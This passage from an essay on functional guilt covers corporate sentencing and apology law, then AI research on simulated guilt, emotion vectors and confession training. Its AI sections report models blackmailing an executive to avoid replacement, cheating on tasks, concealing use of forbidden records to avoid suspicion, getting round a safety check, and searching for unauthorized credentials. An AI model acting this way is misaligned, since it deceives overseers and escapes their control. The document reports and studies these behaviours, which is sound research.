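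A company earns no points for compensating victims. The court must order it to repair the harm whenever practicable, and the guidelines treat this as making victims whole rather than as punishment. The guidelines also restrict penance. A judge may order community service only if it is reasonably designed to repair the harm from the offence, and a donation to a local charity does not normally qualify. In Björnsson and Hess's profile, by contrast, compensation and penance are both ways for a guilty company to hold itself responsible.

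### How often companies earn the credits

Most convicted organisations accept responsibility, but very few report themselves. Three members of the Commission's staff reviewed its first thirty years of data. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, count 4,946 organisations sentenced from 1992 to 2021. Judges applied the fine rules to only 2,421 of them, mainly because the rules exclude some kinds of crime, including environmental offences, and because some organisations could not pay. Of the organisations to which judges applied the rules:

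- 54.6% received 2 points off for cooperating and accepting responsibility.
- 28.9% received 1 point off for accepting responsibility alone.
- 1.5% received 5 points off for also reporting the offence.
- 14.8% received no credit of this kind.

Only 11 organisations in thirty years received the credit for an effective compliance programme, and none of them had reported its offence. Judges far more often found that people in authority were involved in the offence or tolerated it, and added points for this in 58.3% of cases.

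Recent figures are similar. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* lists 110 cases for fiscal year 2025, 36 of them under the fine rules. The Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* shows that none of those 36 organizations received credit for reporting its own offence. The table compares these results with the Commission's figures for 2021, 2022 and 2023.

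| Fiscal year | Organisations under the fine rules | Reported the offence | Cooperated | Accepted responsibility only | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 32 | 2 | 17 | 11 | 2 |
| 2022 | 35 | 2 | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| 2023 | 45 | 1 | 18 | 17 | 9 |
| 2025 | 36 | 0 | 15 | 14 | 7 |

Across these four years, 5 of 148 organisations earned the largest credit. The data probably understate how often companies own up before they are caught, because they cover only organisations that a court convicted. Companies that report themselves are probably much more common in cases where prosecutors agreed not to bring charges or to suspend them, which the data leave out. The figures for compliance programmes have the same limitation, since a company with a good programme may avoid committing the crime or persuade prosecutors not to charge it.

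The figures for accepting responsibility are also weak evidence of contrition. Over the thirty years, 92.8% of sentenced organisations pleaded guilty, and a timely plea with truthful admissions is normally enough for the 1-point credit. Many defendants plead guilty because they expect to lose at trial. Most of these organisations were also much smaller than BP. About 70% had fewer than 50 employees, and the median fine was $100,000. In a firm with six employees, the owner may be the only person whose decisions matter, and it may be hard to distinguish the firm's acceptance of responsibility from hers.

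### How a company can avoid prosecution

A company that admits wrongdoing early enough may never be sentenced. In March 2026 the Justice Department issued a single policy on when its prosecutors should reward companies for coming forward. It is the first such policy to cover all the Department's criminal work except antitrust enforcement, according to Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

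According to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully, and carries out "timely and appropriate remediation", provided there are no aggravating factors. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can still get a reduced penalty, although the new policy makes the reduction smaller than before. Some companies can also get credit for reporting to a different government agency.

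A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* describes the new policy as markedly similar to one that the Department's Criminal Division adopted in May 2025. For its remediation to count under that earlier policy, a company had to find and address the root causes of the misconduct, put an effective compliance programme in place, discipline the employees responsible and keep proper business records. It also had to take any further steps needed to show that it recognised how serious the misconduct was, accepted responsibility and had reduced the risk of a repeat.

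At the pharmacy company, this would mean asking why the billing staff went along with the director's fraud. If they earned bonuses for every order billed, the company would have to change the bonuses as well as dismiss the director. The policy therefore requires something close to functional guilt, and more of it than the sentencing guidelines do.

Prosecutors also have practical reasons to want this. The Department learns of crimes it might never have discovered and gets evidence against individual employees. A company that has fixed the cause of its offense is less likely to offend again.

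### Remorse in individual offenders

The written rules for individuals are similar to those for companies. Under a separate part of the federal guidelines, a defendant who clearly accepts responsibility moves two steps down the scale that determines the recommended prison term. In serious cases, he can move down a third step by pleading guilty early. As with companies, the credit is not meant for someone who contests the facts at trial and expresses remorse only after conviction.

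But judges and juries often want to know what a human offender feels. Nevada forced David Riggins to take a strong antipsychotic drug during his murder trial, and the jury sentenced him to death. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1992. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with that decision and worried that such drugs could make a defendant look cold and unfeeling. He wrote that those who choose the sentence must try "to know the heart and mind of the offender", including whether he is contrite.

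There is evidence that jurors care about remorse. Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells interviewed people who had served on capital juries in South Carolina. *But Was He Sorry?* (1998) reported that jurors who believed the defendant was sorry were more likely to favour life imprisonment over death. The legal scholar Susan Bandes has argued, however, that there is little evidence that people can judge remorse from a defendant's face or posture.

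The law may do without remorse from companies because judges have other ways to tell whether a company will reoffend, not simply because they can't find any remorse. As with forgiveness, a person's remorse may matter to a judge partly as evidence that he won't do it again, and she has few other ways of finding out. With a company, she can read its board minutes, inspect its new procedures and require regular reports. She can't order a person to feel guilty, but she can order a company to set up a compliance programme. Grilli and colleagues report that courts did so for about a fifth of the organisations they sentenced from 2000 to 2021.

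That explanation does not cover everything jurors may want from a murderer. Some probably also think he owes it to the victim's family to feel terrible, whatever he is likely to do in future. This is close to Carlsson's idea of deserved guilt, and the organisational guidelines contain nothing like it.

### Contrition in Australian and English law

Under section 16A of Australia's federal Crimes Act 1914, a court must consider how far a person has shown contrition for an offence, by making reparation or in any other way. "Person" here includes a company. Reparation can therefore support a lower sentence as evidence of contrition, whereas the American guidelines require repair but give no points for it.

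In 2017 the Federal Court of Australia fined the Japanese shipping company NYK A$25 million for taking part in a cartel. This was half what the judge would otherwise have imposed. He reduced the fine because of NYK's early guilty plea and cooperation, together with the contrition he thought was inherent in them. He did not need a separate finding about anyone's feelings, and it is hard to see what one would have added. Australian courts can thus speak of a company's contrition in a functional sense without saying that the company felt anything.

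England's sentencing guidelines for environmental offences list self-reporting, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility as reasons for a lower sentence for both individuals and organisations, but they list remorse only for individuals. A polluting company can therefore get credit for doing what a remorseful person would do, although the guidelines don't describe this as remorse.

The difference may be mostly in vocabulary, because both countries reward companies for similar conduct. Someone who thinks contrition must be felt would say that Australian courts are speaking loosely, while someone who thinks functional guilt is enough would call the English guideline needlessly cautious. Neither side can settle the argument by citing a statute, since a legislature can use a word however it likes.

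### Whether the law recognises functional guilt or pays for useful conduct

American practice offers defenders of functional guilt a good deal of support. Together, the guidelines and the Justice Department's policy call for a company to recognise its wrong, investigate it, admit it, repair the harm and change its ways. These are the main elements of Björnsson and Hess's profile, and the rules concern whether the company itself shows them.

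The 1-point credit is perhaps the best evidence that this is more than a bargain, because the judge has to decide whether the company has really accepted responsibility. A company that pleads guilty can lose the credit by acting as though it had done nothing wrong. In rare cases, a company that admits the facts and goes to trial only to challenge the law can still get it. If the government wanted only to avoid the cost of a trial, it would give the credit to every company that pleaded guilty and to no others.

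However, the history of the rules suggests a more practical purpose. According to Grilli and colleagues, the Commission's first draft, in 1986, set out two approaches, one emphasising punishment according to culpability and the other emphasising deterrence. By 1988 a staff paper argued that the key was to choose penalties that gave organisations "the most desirable incentives for their compliance efforts". The commissioners later asked for a draft that would use economic incentives to make companies police themselves, and the final version lists both just punishment and deterrence among its aims.

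The size of the credits fits this purpose. Accepting responsibility is worth 1 point, cooperation adds 1, and prompt reporting adds 3. If the points are an incentive, it makes sense that reporting earns the most, because the government may learn of a crime it would otherwise have missed. It would be odd for recognition of the wrong to count for so little if the points measured guilt.

Motive doesn't affect the credit either. A company gets 5 points off whether it reports its fraud as a matter of principle or because its lawyers have calculated that reporting will cut the minimum fine by $10 million. Only the principled report is a direct response in Björnsson and Hess's sense.

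The discount makes the two companies harder to tell apart, because it gives every company a financial reason to confess. Without it, an early confession would be fairly good evidence that a company cared about more than its own interests. As with apologies, better evidence would come from cases where confessing costs more than it saves.

Timing raises a separate difficulty, because the pharmacy company's blameworthiness was fixed when it sent the last false bill. Its later confession seems to make it better than a company that hides the evidence, but it is less clear that the confession makes the fraud less blameworthy. If it doesn't, the "culpability score" measures more than blameworthiness. The same difficulty arises for people, because a murderer's remorse does not change what he did. Judges who reduce his sentence may think that he now needs less punishment, or that his remorse shows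 he was never as callous as he seemed.

The other parts of the score are easier to interpret as measuring blame. The U.S. Sentencing Commission explains that a company is more culpable when the people who run it take part in a crime or deliberately ignore it, and that this is more of a breach of trust in larger organisations. The credit for a compliance programme also concerns how careful the company was before the crime. With the same $10 million base fine, a company with a good programme and no guilty managers would have a score of 2 and face $4–8 million before any other credit, compared with $20–40 million for a company with a score of 10. This gives companies some of the protection that Sepinwall thinks they lack, because the fine depends on the company's own fault as well as on how many others it might deter.

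Sepinwall could reply that deterrence explains this too, since the prospect of a lower fine gives companies a reason to be careful. She could also point out that the guidelines set no such limit for an organisation that exists mainly to commit crimes. The judge must fine it enough to take all its net assets, subject to the legal maximum. But deterrence may not be the whole explanation, because many people would think it unfair to fine the careful company as heavily as the reckless one, even if that would deter other companies more.

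On balance, the aim of rewarding useful conduct better explains the credits for what a company does after its crime, and a judgement about fault plausibly explains much of the rest of the score. Neither explanation requires the company to feel anything. The rules show that a legal system can distinguish more culpable companies from less culpable ones by their structure and conduct. This does not refute Sepinwall or Carlsson, who can accept that such distinctions are useful and still deny that a company deserves blame.

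### Which steps an AI system could take

The organisational guidelines cover only legal persons other than individuals, so they do not apply to AI systems. But suppose an AI agent handles the pharmacy's billing, and sends the false bills because it has learned that this helps it meet a revenue target. The agent could take some of the credited steps itself, and the pharmacy or the developer that trained the model would have to take others.

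| Step | What the AI agent could do | What only a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance programme | Check its own bills against the delivery records | Decide on the checks, test them and give someone authority to stop the agent |
| Reporting | Flag the false bills to the pharmacy, or to the authorities if it has a way to contact them | Make a report that counts as the company's own |
| Cooperation | Find the relevant bills and answer investigators' questions | Hand over complete logs, and let investigators test the model |
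| Acceptance of responsibility | Produce an admission and stop sending false bills | Plead guilty, and send a chief executive to court |
| Repair | Identify the false bills and calculate what the insurer lost | Pay the money back |
| Removing the cause | Save a note that changes how it handles later bills | Change the revenue target, retrain the model or withdraw it |

The agent could help most early on, in discovering and reporting the fraud. It may be able to go through every bill in minutes, and it has no colleagues to protect. But if it reported the pharmacy to the authorities without permission, the pharmacy would get no credit, as with the accountant who secretly tips off the government. If the pharmacy had instructed it to report any fraud it found, the report could count as the pharmacy's own.

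An AI agent's cooperation is harder to verify than a company's. Investigators can compare what a company tells them with emails and minutes that its staff wrote at the time. When they ask an AI agent why it sent the false bills, it can produce a fluent answer that does not describe the process that led to them. The logs show what the agent did but may not fully show why, so investigators might need the developer's help to run the same model again under different conditions.

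The agent depends most on others to remove the cause of the fraud. If the revenue target led to it, the pharmacy can change the target. If the model tends to falsify records under pressure, the fault may lie in its training, and other businesses that use the model will have the same problem. The pharmacy may be unable to fix this, and only the developer could retrain the model for everyone.

A discount gives the pharmacy a reason to confess because it saves the pharmacy money, but it is also unclear what a lower fine could mean to the agent, which has no money to lose. A developer could instead reward a model during training for admitting its mistakes, which might make it admit them more often. But this training would have the same drawback as the sentencing discount, because the model might learn to admit wrongdoing whenever doing so was likely to earn a reward, whether or not it had done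 anything wrong.

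## Experiments on guilt-like states in AI systems

Simple computer programs presumably feel nothing, so researchers can use them to test whether a substitute for guilt that involves no feeling changes behaviour the way guilt does in people. Other researchers have looked for guilt-like states inside language models or trained models to admit their misconduct.

### Simulated guilt

In July 2025 the computer scientist Theodor Cimpeanu and his colleagues published a study of simulated guilt in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*. An earlier version, *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), had already described the model. Its agents are very simple programs that repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game like the one Ketelaar and Au used with people. In one version, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, while an agent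 that defects does neither. An agent always does better in a single round by defecting, but two agents that both cooperate gain 1 point each per round, while two that both defect gain nothing. Each game lasts ten rounds.

Each agent has a counter that rises by 1 whenever the agent defects. In agents without guilt, the counter has no effect. Agents with guilt must immediately give up some points to bring the counter back down. Nobody receives these points, so the agents are punishing themselves rather than compensating their partners.

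After giving up points for defecting, some guilty agents start cooperating, while others keep defecting. The agents also differ in whether their guilt depends on the partner. An agent with non-social guilt gives up points whenever it defects. An agent with social guilt checks on its partner, and gives up no points if the partner defects without giving up any. Checking may also lose the agent points.

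Suppose the penalty is 1 point and checking is free. The rules then give these scores over ten rounds:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social guilt, then cooperates | The same | 8 | 8 |
| Social guilt, then cooperates if its partner pays too | Always defects, no guilt | 0 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt, then cooperates | Always defects, no guilt | −10 | 18 |

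The agent with non-social guilt reforms after the first round, and its partner exploits it in the other nine. Social guilt prevents this.

Cimpeanu and colleagues show that the penalty must also exceed what an agent gives up by cooperating, which is 1 point here, for reforming agents to have the advantage over agents that accept the penalty and keep defecting. If the penalty were only 0.1 points, an agent that accepted it every round but kept defecting would score 17 against a partner with social guilt, because the partner would see the penalties and start cooperating. Two reforming agents would score only 8.9 each.

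After playing, each agent compares its score with a randomly chosen agent's and may copy that agent's strategy. If the other agent has 2 more points, the probability of copying is 88%. When every agent played every other, non-social guilt did not spread. Social guilt spread only if checking took few points, and it was most common when the penalty was about equal to the points an agent gave up by cooperating.

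Guilt did better when 900 agents were placed on a grid and played only with their four nearest neighbours. When agents lost few or no points by checking, reforming agents with social guilt dominated the grid for penalties from about 1 to 8 points. Even non-social guilt could survive, because guilty agents formed clusters that protected them from defectors. Non-social guilt became common in networks where a few agents had many connections, if cooperation was valuable enough.

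These results support Björnsson and Hess on one point, since a penalty the agents did not feel was enough to sustain cooperation. But the researchers wrote the rule that makes an agent cooperate after taking the penalty. The simulation tested whether agents with this rule would outscore the others, not whether guilt would lead an agent to reform.

The agents also cannot recognise a wrong, because the rules count every defection as one. Social guilt is also oddly conditional on the other party's remorse. If the pharmacy clerk cheated a customer who had once cheated him, he might owe the customer an apology even if the customer had never been sorry.

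Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* quotes the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who has used game theory to study how guilt evolved. She cautions that simulations like these contain many assumptions, so a single study can't support strong conclusions. She also says it is hard to specify what would count as a real penalty for an AI system. In the simulation, an agent can check whether its partner has taken a penalty. A present-day chatbot loses nothing by apologising, or as Rosenstock puts it, "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry". Such an apology has the same weakness as the 0.1-point penalty, but to a greater degree, because an agent can apologise every time and never change. Rosenstock adds that people who cannot see inside a system may be unable to tell whether it is only feigning remorse.

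### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can now partly examine the internal workings of language models. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, summarises findings from a study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The team chose 171 words for emotions and asked the model to write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations, and identified the pattern characteristic of each emotion, called its emotion vector.

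Anthropic uses the example of guilt to explain why a model would contain such patterns. A character consumed by guilt makes different choices from one who feels vindicated, so a model that represents the difference can better predict what comes next in a story. Developers later train the model to play the part of a helpful assistant, and it may use the same patterns to produce the assistant's behaviour.

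The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user told the model how much Tylenol he had taken and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, although only the number in the message changed.

An emotion vector might be active without affecting what the model does, so the researchers tested its effect by steering. They replaced the model's activations at some point, *h*, with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the emotion vector, and let the model continue. A positive *α* strengthens the emotion and a negative one weakens it.

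Researchers tested the effect of steering a model's emotion vectors in a scenario where the model works as an email assistant at an invented company. It learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of the model that Anthropic did not release resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and weakened the "calm" one, and fell to 0% when they did the opposite. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

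Other emotions had less predictable effects. Weakening the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, as if the model had lost some of its hesitation. A moderate increase in "anger" also made blackmail more common, but after a large increase, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage over the executive.

In another test, the model had programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating. Strengthening "desperate" made it cheat more, but its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. A model's words may therefore show no sign of the state influencing it. Judging a model's contrition from the tone of its apology is like judging a defendant's remorse from their face, but even less reliable.

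The experiments show that a language model can have states that resemble emotions in their causes and effects. The steering results in Anthropic's summary concern desperation, calm, anger, nervousness and how pleasant an emotion is, but not guilt. To show that a guilt vector has some of the effects of guilt, researchers would have to strengthen it after the model had done something wrong and test whether the model became more likely to admit the wrong and repair it.

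Anthropic also found that emotion vectors are mostly "local". They represent the emotion most relevant to what the model is currently reading or about to write, not a lasting mood. When the model writes a story, the vectors temporarily follow the character's emotions. A guilt vector could therefore be active because the model is describing somebody else's guilt. A local state also could not by itself keep attention on a case for months, as the pharmacy company's guilt did with the diabetic woman's case.

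Anthropic calls these states "functional emotions" and says the findings do not show whether language models feel anything.

### The guilt feature in Claude Mythos Preview

Five days later, Anthropic reported a state that its researchers had labelled as guilt. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the abilities and risks of a more powerful model, which the company released only to selected partners. The researchers analysed activations in early versions of the model. Anthropic believes that the destructive behaviour they examined is much rarer and less severe in the final version.

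This time the researchers trained a second network to break the model's activations into many components, called features, instead of starting with a list of emotions. They interpreted features partly by looking at the texts that activated them most, and labelled one feature "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

They then looked for training sessions in which features of this kind were unusually active. They discarded groups of sessions in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. This makes it less likely that the remaining cases were about somebody else's guilt.

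In one remaining session, the model's task involved deleting some files, but because of a set-up mistake it had no tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead. The guilt feature became active while the model was planning this.

The feature was at least active in connection with the model's own conduct, when a scrupulous person might have hesitated. But the model went ahead, and Anthropic does not report that it admitted anything afterwards. It's also unclear whether the model had anything to feel guilty about, since emptying the files was a valid solution to the task. Anthropic worried that if training rewards a model for ignoring a restriction when it represents doing so as wrong, the model might learn to ignore other restrictions too.

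The label also combines guilt with shame, which makes people more likely to hide a wrong than to admit it. In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. One accidentally found the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read. It used the answer without saying so, and made its result look less precise to avoid suspicion. Features connected with cheating and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. The model registered the violation and concealed it, which is closer to functional shame, or to simple dishonesty, than to functional guilt. Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

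A model can also register that it is breaking a rule without judging that this is wrong. In another session, an automatic safety check blocked part of what the model was writing, and the model planned a way around it. Features for violating policy and for secrecy were active, but the output of a tool that turns activations into sentences described the workaround as legitimate. The tool's output can include made-up details, so this is not strong evidence of what the model represented. Still, Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the fact that the model was getting around a check, not a judgment that this was wrong. Levy's anthropologist is in a similar position when she knowingly breaks a local rule but sees nothing wrong with doing so.

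### Whether unpleasant emotions restrain a model

Guilt is unpleasant, and the prospect of feeling it can keep people from doing wrong. Anthropic's researchers tested whether emotion vectors could restrain Mythos Preview in a similar way. They took real sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before the act and had the model continue under different kinds of steering.

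Strengthening the vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did those for traits such as caution and perfectionism. Without steering, positive emotion vectors also tended to be more active before destructive acts than before the model stopped to think. Anthropic found this pattern somewhat unexpected and suggests that it resembles how people in a bad mood ruminate and feel less able to act.

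Emotions seem to affect models' moral judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that inducing positive emotions raised their ratings of an act's acceptability by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, while negative emotions lowered them by up to 1.15 points. These effects reversed up to 20% of the models' verdicts on whether an act was acceptable, though more capable models were less susceptible.

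However, unpleasant emotions do not always make models behave better. Desperation made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail and cheat, while calm made it less likely to. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results do not contradict each other. Perhaps desperation makes a model do whatever will get it out of trouble, while frustration makes it stop and check. Either way, researchers cannot predict what a guilt vector would do just from guilt being unpleasant.

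Anthropic also suggests that Mythos Preview has a "guilt/refusal circuit". The idea came from a session in which the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When the researchers weakened this feature, the model no longer considered searching for credentials and went about its task in ordinary ways. Strengthening the feature also reduced the search, because the model often declared the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other sessions, a moderate increase in such a feature made misconduct more likely, and only a larger increase led to refusals.

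Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both a kind of act and a negative attitude towards it. A small increase activates the model's representation of the act, which makes the model more likely to do it. A large increase also activates the negative attitude, and the model refuses.

This explains the results quite well, but there is little evidence that the negative attitude is guilt. The researchers compared the feature with their emotion vectors and found that the ten most similar all represented unpleasant, agitated emotions. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", which are more like indignation than guilt. Even these were not very similar to the feature, scoring 0.13 on a measure where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The circuit also operates before the model acts. It might work as a conscience, but blame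 calls for a response to something the agent has already done.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of a more recent model that the company released in June, reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them.

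Readings of a model's emotions can also depend on who the model believes is questioning it. *Fable and Mythos model welfare* reports that Mythos 5 registered more joy and less fear when interviewers introduced themselves as Anthropic's model welfare team. A reading of guilt might likewise change if the model believed an investigator was questioning it.

### Whether these states are emotions

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has even functional emotions, though not because it lacks a body or conscious feelings. In their view, an emotion serves to interpret a situation and to reorganise how the whole system responds to it.

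Goldenberg and Gross think Claude partly meets the first condition, because its vectors respond to context. But the same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain-imaging studies have not found a distinct, consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. To them, a "fear" vector that always takes the same form looks more like a concept of fear than like being afraid. This objection is not decisive, because they also say that emotions need not take any specific physical form. A system quite unlike a brain might use one consistent pattern for fear and still respond flexibly, if different circumstances activated that pattern in different systems.

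Their second objection is stronger. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up her decisions and prepares her body to act, and these changes persist until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross find nothing like this in Claude, whose computation has the same fixed structure at every step. They think its emotion vectors influence what it writes in the same way as any other information about the context.

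The experiments on Mythos Preview partly answer this objection, because emotion vectors changed how the model reached decisions, specifically how much it deliberated before acting, and not just what it wrote. But the experiments do not show that the change lasts for a whole episode or affects several abilities at once, which is what Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

When a group faces a common threat, its collective attention narrows and its decisions speed up, which Goldenberg and Gross regard as a real emotion spread across many people. By this standard, the pharmacy company comes closer to guilt than Claude does, because its inquiry changed what its staff paid attention to and how they made decisions, and the effects lasted for years. Sepinwall could reply that Goldenberg and Gross's groups consist of people who can feel afraid, so their example does not show that an emotion can exist where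 nobody feels anything.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that emotion vectors influence what models do, but thinks that this could have a fairly dull explanation. Human writing already connects guilt with apologies and fear with running away. A model that learns to predict this writing will learn the connections, and its concept of guilt may then affect its output without the model having any guilt of its own. Zare argues that an emotion becomes part of an agent's character only if the agent meets three further conditions:

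- **Stakes of its own.** Something must matter to the system's ability to keep functioning, as a low battery matters to a robot. A sentence saying that the battery is low is not enough, because the system can ignore it.
- **Continuity over time.** The system's past must change how it evaluates what happens next. A stored log that it can look up is not enough.
- **An integrated model of itself.** The system must keep track of its own history, abilities and commitments, so that it can treat an act as its own.

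Zare thinks current language models generally lack all three. They are conditions for having a character, so a system might have some of guilt's functions without meeting every one. But guilt seems to need the last two, because it concerns one's own past actions and is supposed to affect later ones.

It is less clear that guilt requires an agent to have stakes of its own. When the pharmacy clerk feels guilty about the insulin, his guilt concerns the woman's health rather than his own. An AI agent might be indifferent to its own survival and still give great weight to hers. Zare could answer that if nothing matters to the agent, her health cannot matter to it either. But this is close to the claim that only a feeling agent can have moral reasons, which Semler would dispute.

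Zare also asks whether a system distinguishes events it caused from events it has only read about. Researchers could test this with the pharmacy's AI agent, which might keep a note about the woman it harmed. They could give one copy of the agent a note about its own mistake and another copy a note about a mistake at a different pharmacy. If both copies then behaved identically, the notes would have worked as safety advice, and there would be no reason to call the response guilt.

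### Training models to confess

Developers can also train models to admit violations without looking for an emotion behind the admission. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own violations. After answering a user, the model receives another message requesting a confession. It then lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

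In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter with a word count after each sentence, but some of the counts were false. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

The training rewards the answer and the confession separately. The answer's reward depends on its quality, while the confession's reward depends only on how complete and accurate it is. Nothing the model confesses can reduce its reward for the answer. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. Unlike a real informant who confesses to a crime, the model is rewarded for confessing and also keeps the reward it gained from the misconduct.

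OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all its answers, in which case the share of violations left unconfessed would be higher (about 9%, for example, if the model broke its instructions in half of its answers). OpenAI says most failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognized its mistake.

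OpenAI's method discourages false confessions because an inaccurate confession receives a lower reward. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to produce worse answers that the judge rated more highly, yet its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests that giving a true account of what happened is usually easier than inventing one that will convince a judge.

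This makes the confessions useful evidence about what a model has done, but they are less like guilt than the name suggests. The main problem is that a request triggers them, and the model produces a report whether or not it has done anything wrong. It matters less that the model learned to confess through rewards, because for Björnsson and Hess the question is whether recognising the wrong triggers the response now.

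Confessing also does not change how the model later behaves. OpenAI says that confessions reveal misconduct but do not prevent it, and the model faces no penalty for repeating it. A company that reports its own fraud may still have to pay a fine and change its procedures. OpenAI's researchers had good reason to leave out such penalties, since a model that lost reward for confessing might learn to hide more. They also describe the work as a proof of concept, and trained the model on a fairly small scale.

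### How much of guilt the experiments have found

The table compares these findings with the functional profile of guilt that Björnsson and Hess describe.

| Part of the profile | What researchers have found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one is to blame | Models represent some of their own acts as violations while carrying them out | Evidence that a model represents itself as having shown someone too little regard |
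| Attention to one's fault | Negative emotion vectors made a model deliberate more before destructive acts | Attention that continues after the act |
| Emotional reaction | A guilt-and-shame feature was active during a workaround, and other emotion vectors changed behaviour | Evidence that guilt itself changes what a model does |
| Holding oneself responsible | A trained model admitted most of its violations when asked | Unprompted admissions, compensation, and any cost to the model |
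| Changing one's ways | Simulated agents cooperated after paying a penalty, because their programmers made them | A model that changes because it recognised its own wrong |
| Directness | Confessions stayed accurate even when the model could have fooled the judge | Evidence that recognising the wrong triggers the response |

These findings come from different systems, so they cannot simply be added together. Mythos Preview had the guilt feature, GPT-5 Thinking made the confessions, and the only agents that reliably reformed were simple programs following a rule. Functional guilt requires these parts to affect one another, as they did when the pharmacy company compensated the woman and changed its rule because it had found that it wronged her.

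Researchers could look for these connections in a single system. They could run the pharmacy's AI agent in a simulation for several weeks and let it discover in the records that one of its earlier cancellations had put a patient in hospital. They could then measure whether a guilt feature became active, whether the agent reported the mistake without being asked, even when doing so made it less likely to meet its target for unpaid balances, and whether it took more care with other patients afterward. The most important test would be to steer the agent by weakening the guilt feature. If it then reported fewer of its own mistakes, but reported other agents' mistakes as often as before and did the rest of its work as usual, that would be good evidence that the feature served some of the functions of guilt.

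## How companies and AI systems have apologised

An observer can find out what a company did, what it admitted, what it gave up and whether it later did the same thing again, but the record of an apology can't show that anyone felt remorse. One episode is also weak evidence of sincerity, because on Rozeboom's account a company's sincerity depends on the values that guide its decisions, which become apparent over time.

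The philosopher Nick Smith has described a demanding standard for apologies that suits both companies and machines. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz, 2025) lists twelve features of what he calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. The apologiser gets the facts right, accepts responsibility, addresses the victim, promises reform and redress, and feels sorrow or guilt. The apologiser doesn't apologise for a smaller wrong to avoid admitting a serious one. A real apology can lack some of these features. Magnus and colleagues call the opposite extreme a rote apology, such as the recorded message that a bank plays to callers on hold.

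### Mitsubishi and James Murphy

In 1944 and 1945, Mitsubishi forced James Murphy and several hundred other American prisoners of war to work in its Osarizawa copper mine. The prisoners had heat for two hours a day, and pneumonia killed many of them. On 19 July 2015, seven representatives of Mitsubishi Materials Corporation met Murphy privately in Los Angeles. They apologised for depriving the prisoners of food, water, medical treatment and sanitation, then stood and bowed. Murphy said afterwards that he hadn't expected so much feeling.

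Six years earlier, Japan's ambassador had offered a "heartfelt apology" to a long list of people, including prisoners of war. Murphy and many other former prisoners turned their backs and walked out. LeBar thinks the company did better partly because it apologised to the people it had wronged, for what it had done to them.

The company did less well on redress, since it paid Murphy nothing. But in 2016 it agreed to apologise to Chinese forced labourers and pay each of them or their families 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). This is some evidence that it was willing to pay for the same kind of wrong.

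LeBar uses the meeting to bring out a conflict between two claims that many defenders of corporate responsibility accept:

1. Companies are full members of the moral community in their own right.
2. Full members must be able to engage with others through the whole range of reactive attitudes.

If both claims are true, Mitsubishi itself must be capable of remorse. But the remorse Murphy saw belonged to seven men, none of whom had run the mine. LeBar won't solve the problem by making companies second-class members, because the same reasoning might demote people with emotional deficits. He also keeps the second claim, which is central to theories that explain morality through what people owe one another.

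He also considers Tollefsen's suggestion that employees feel emotions on the company's behalf, as she might feel embarrassed for her husband if he slipped and fell. LeBar objects that she can do this because her husband has a point of view for her to share, whereas Mitsubishi has none. He concludes that the executives' remorse was a substitute for the company's rather than a reflection of it, and proposes that Mitsubishi had appointed them as its "affective agents".

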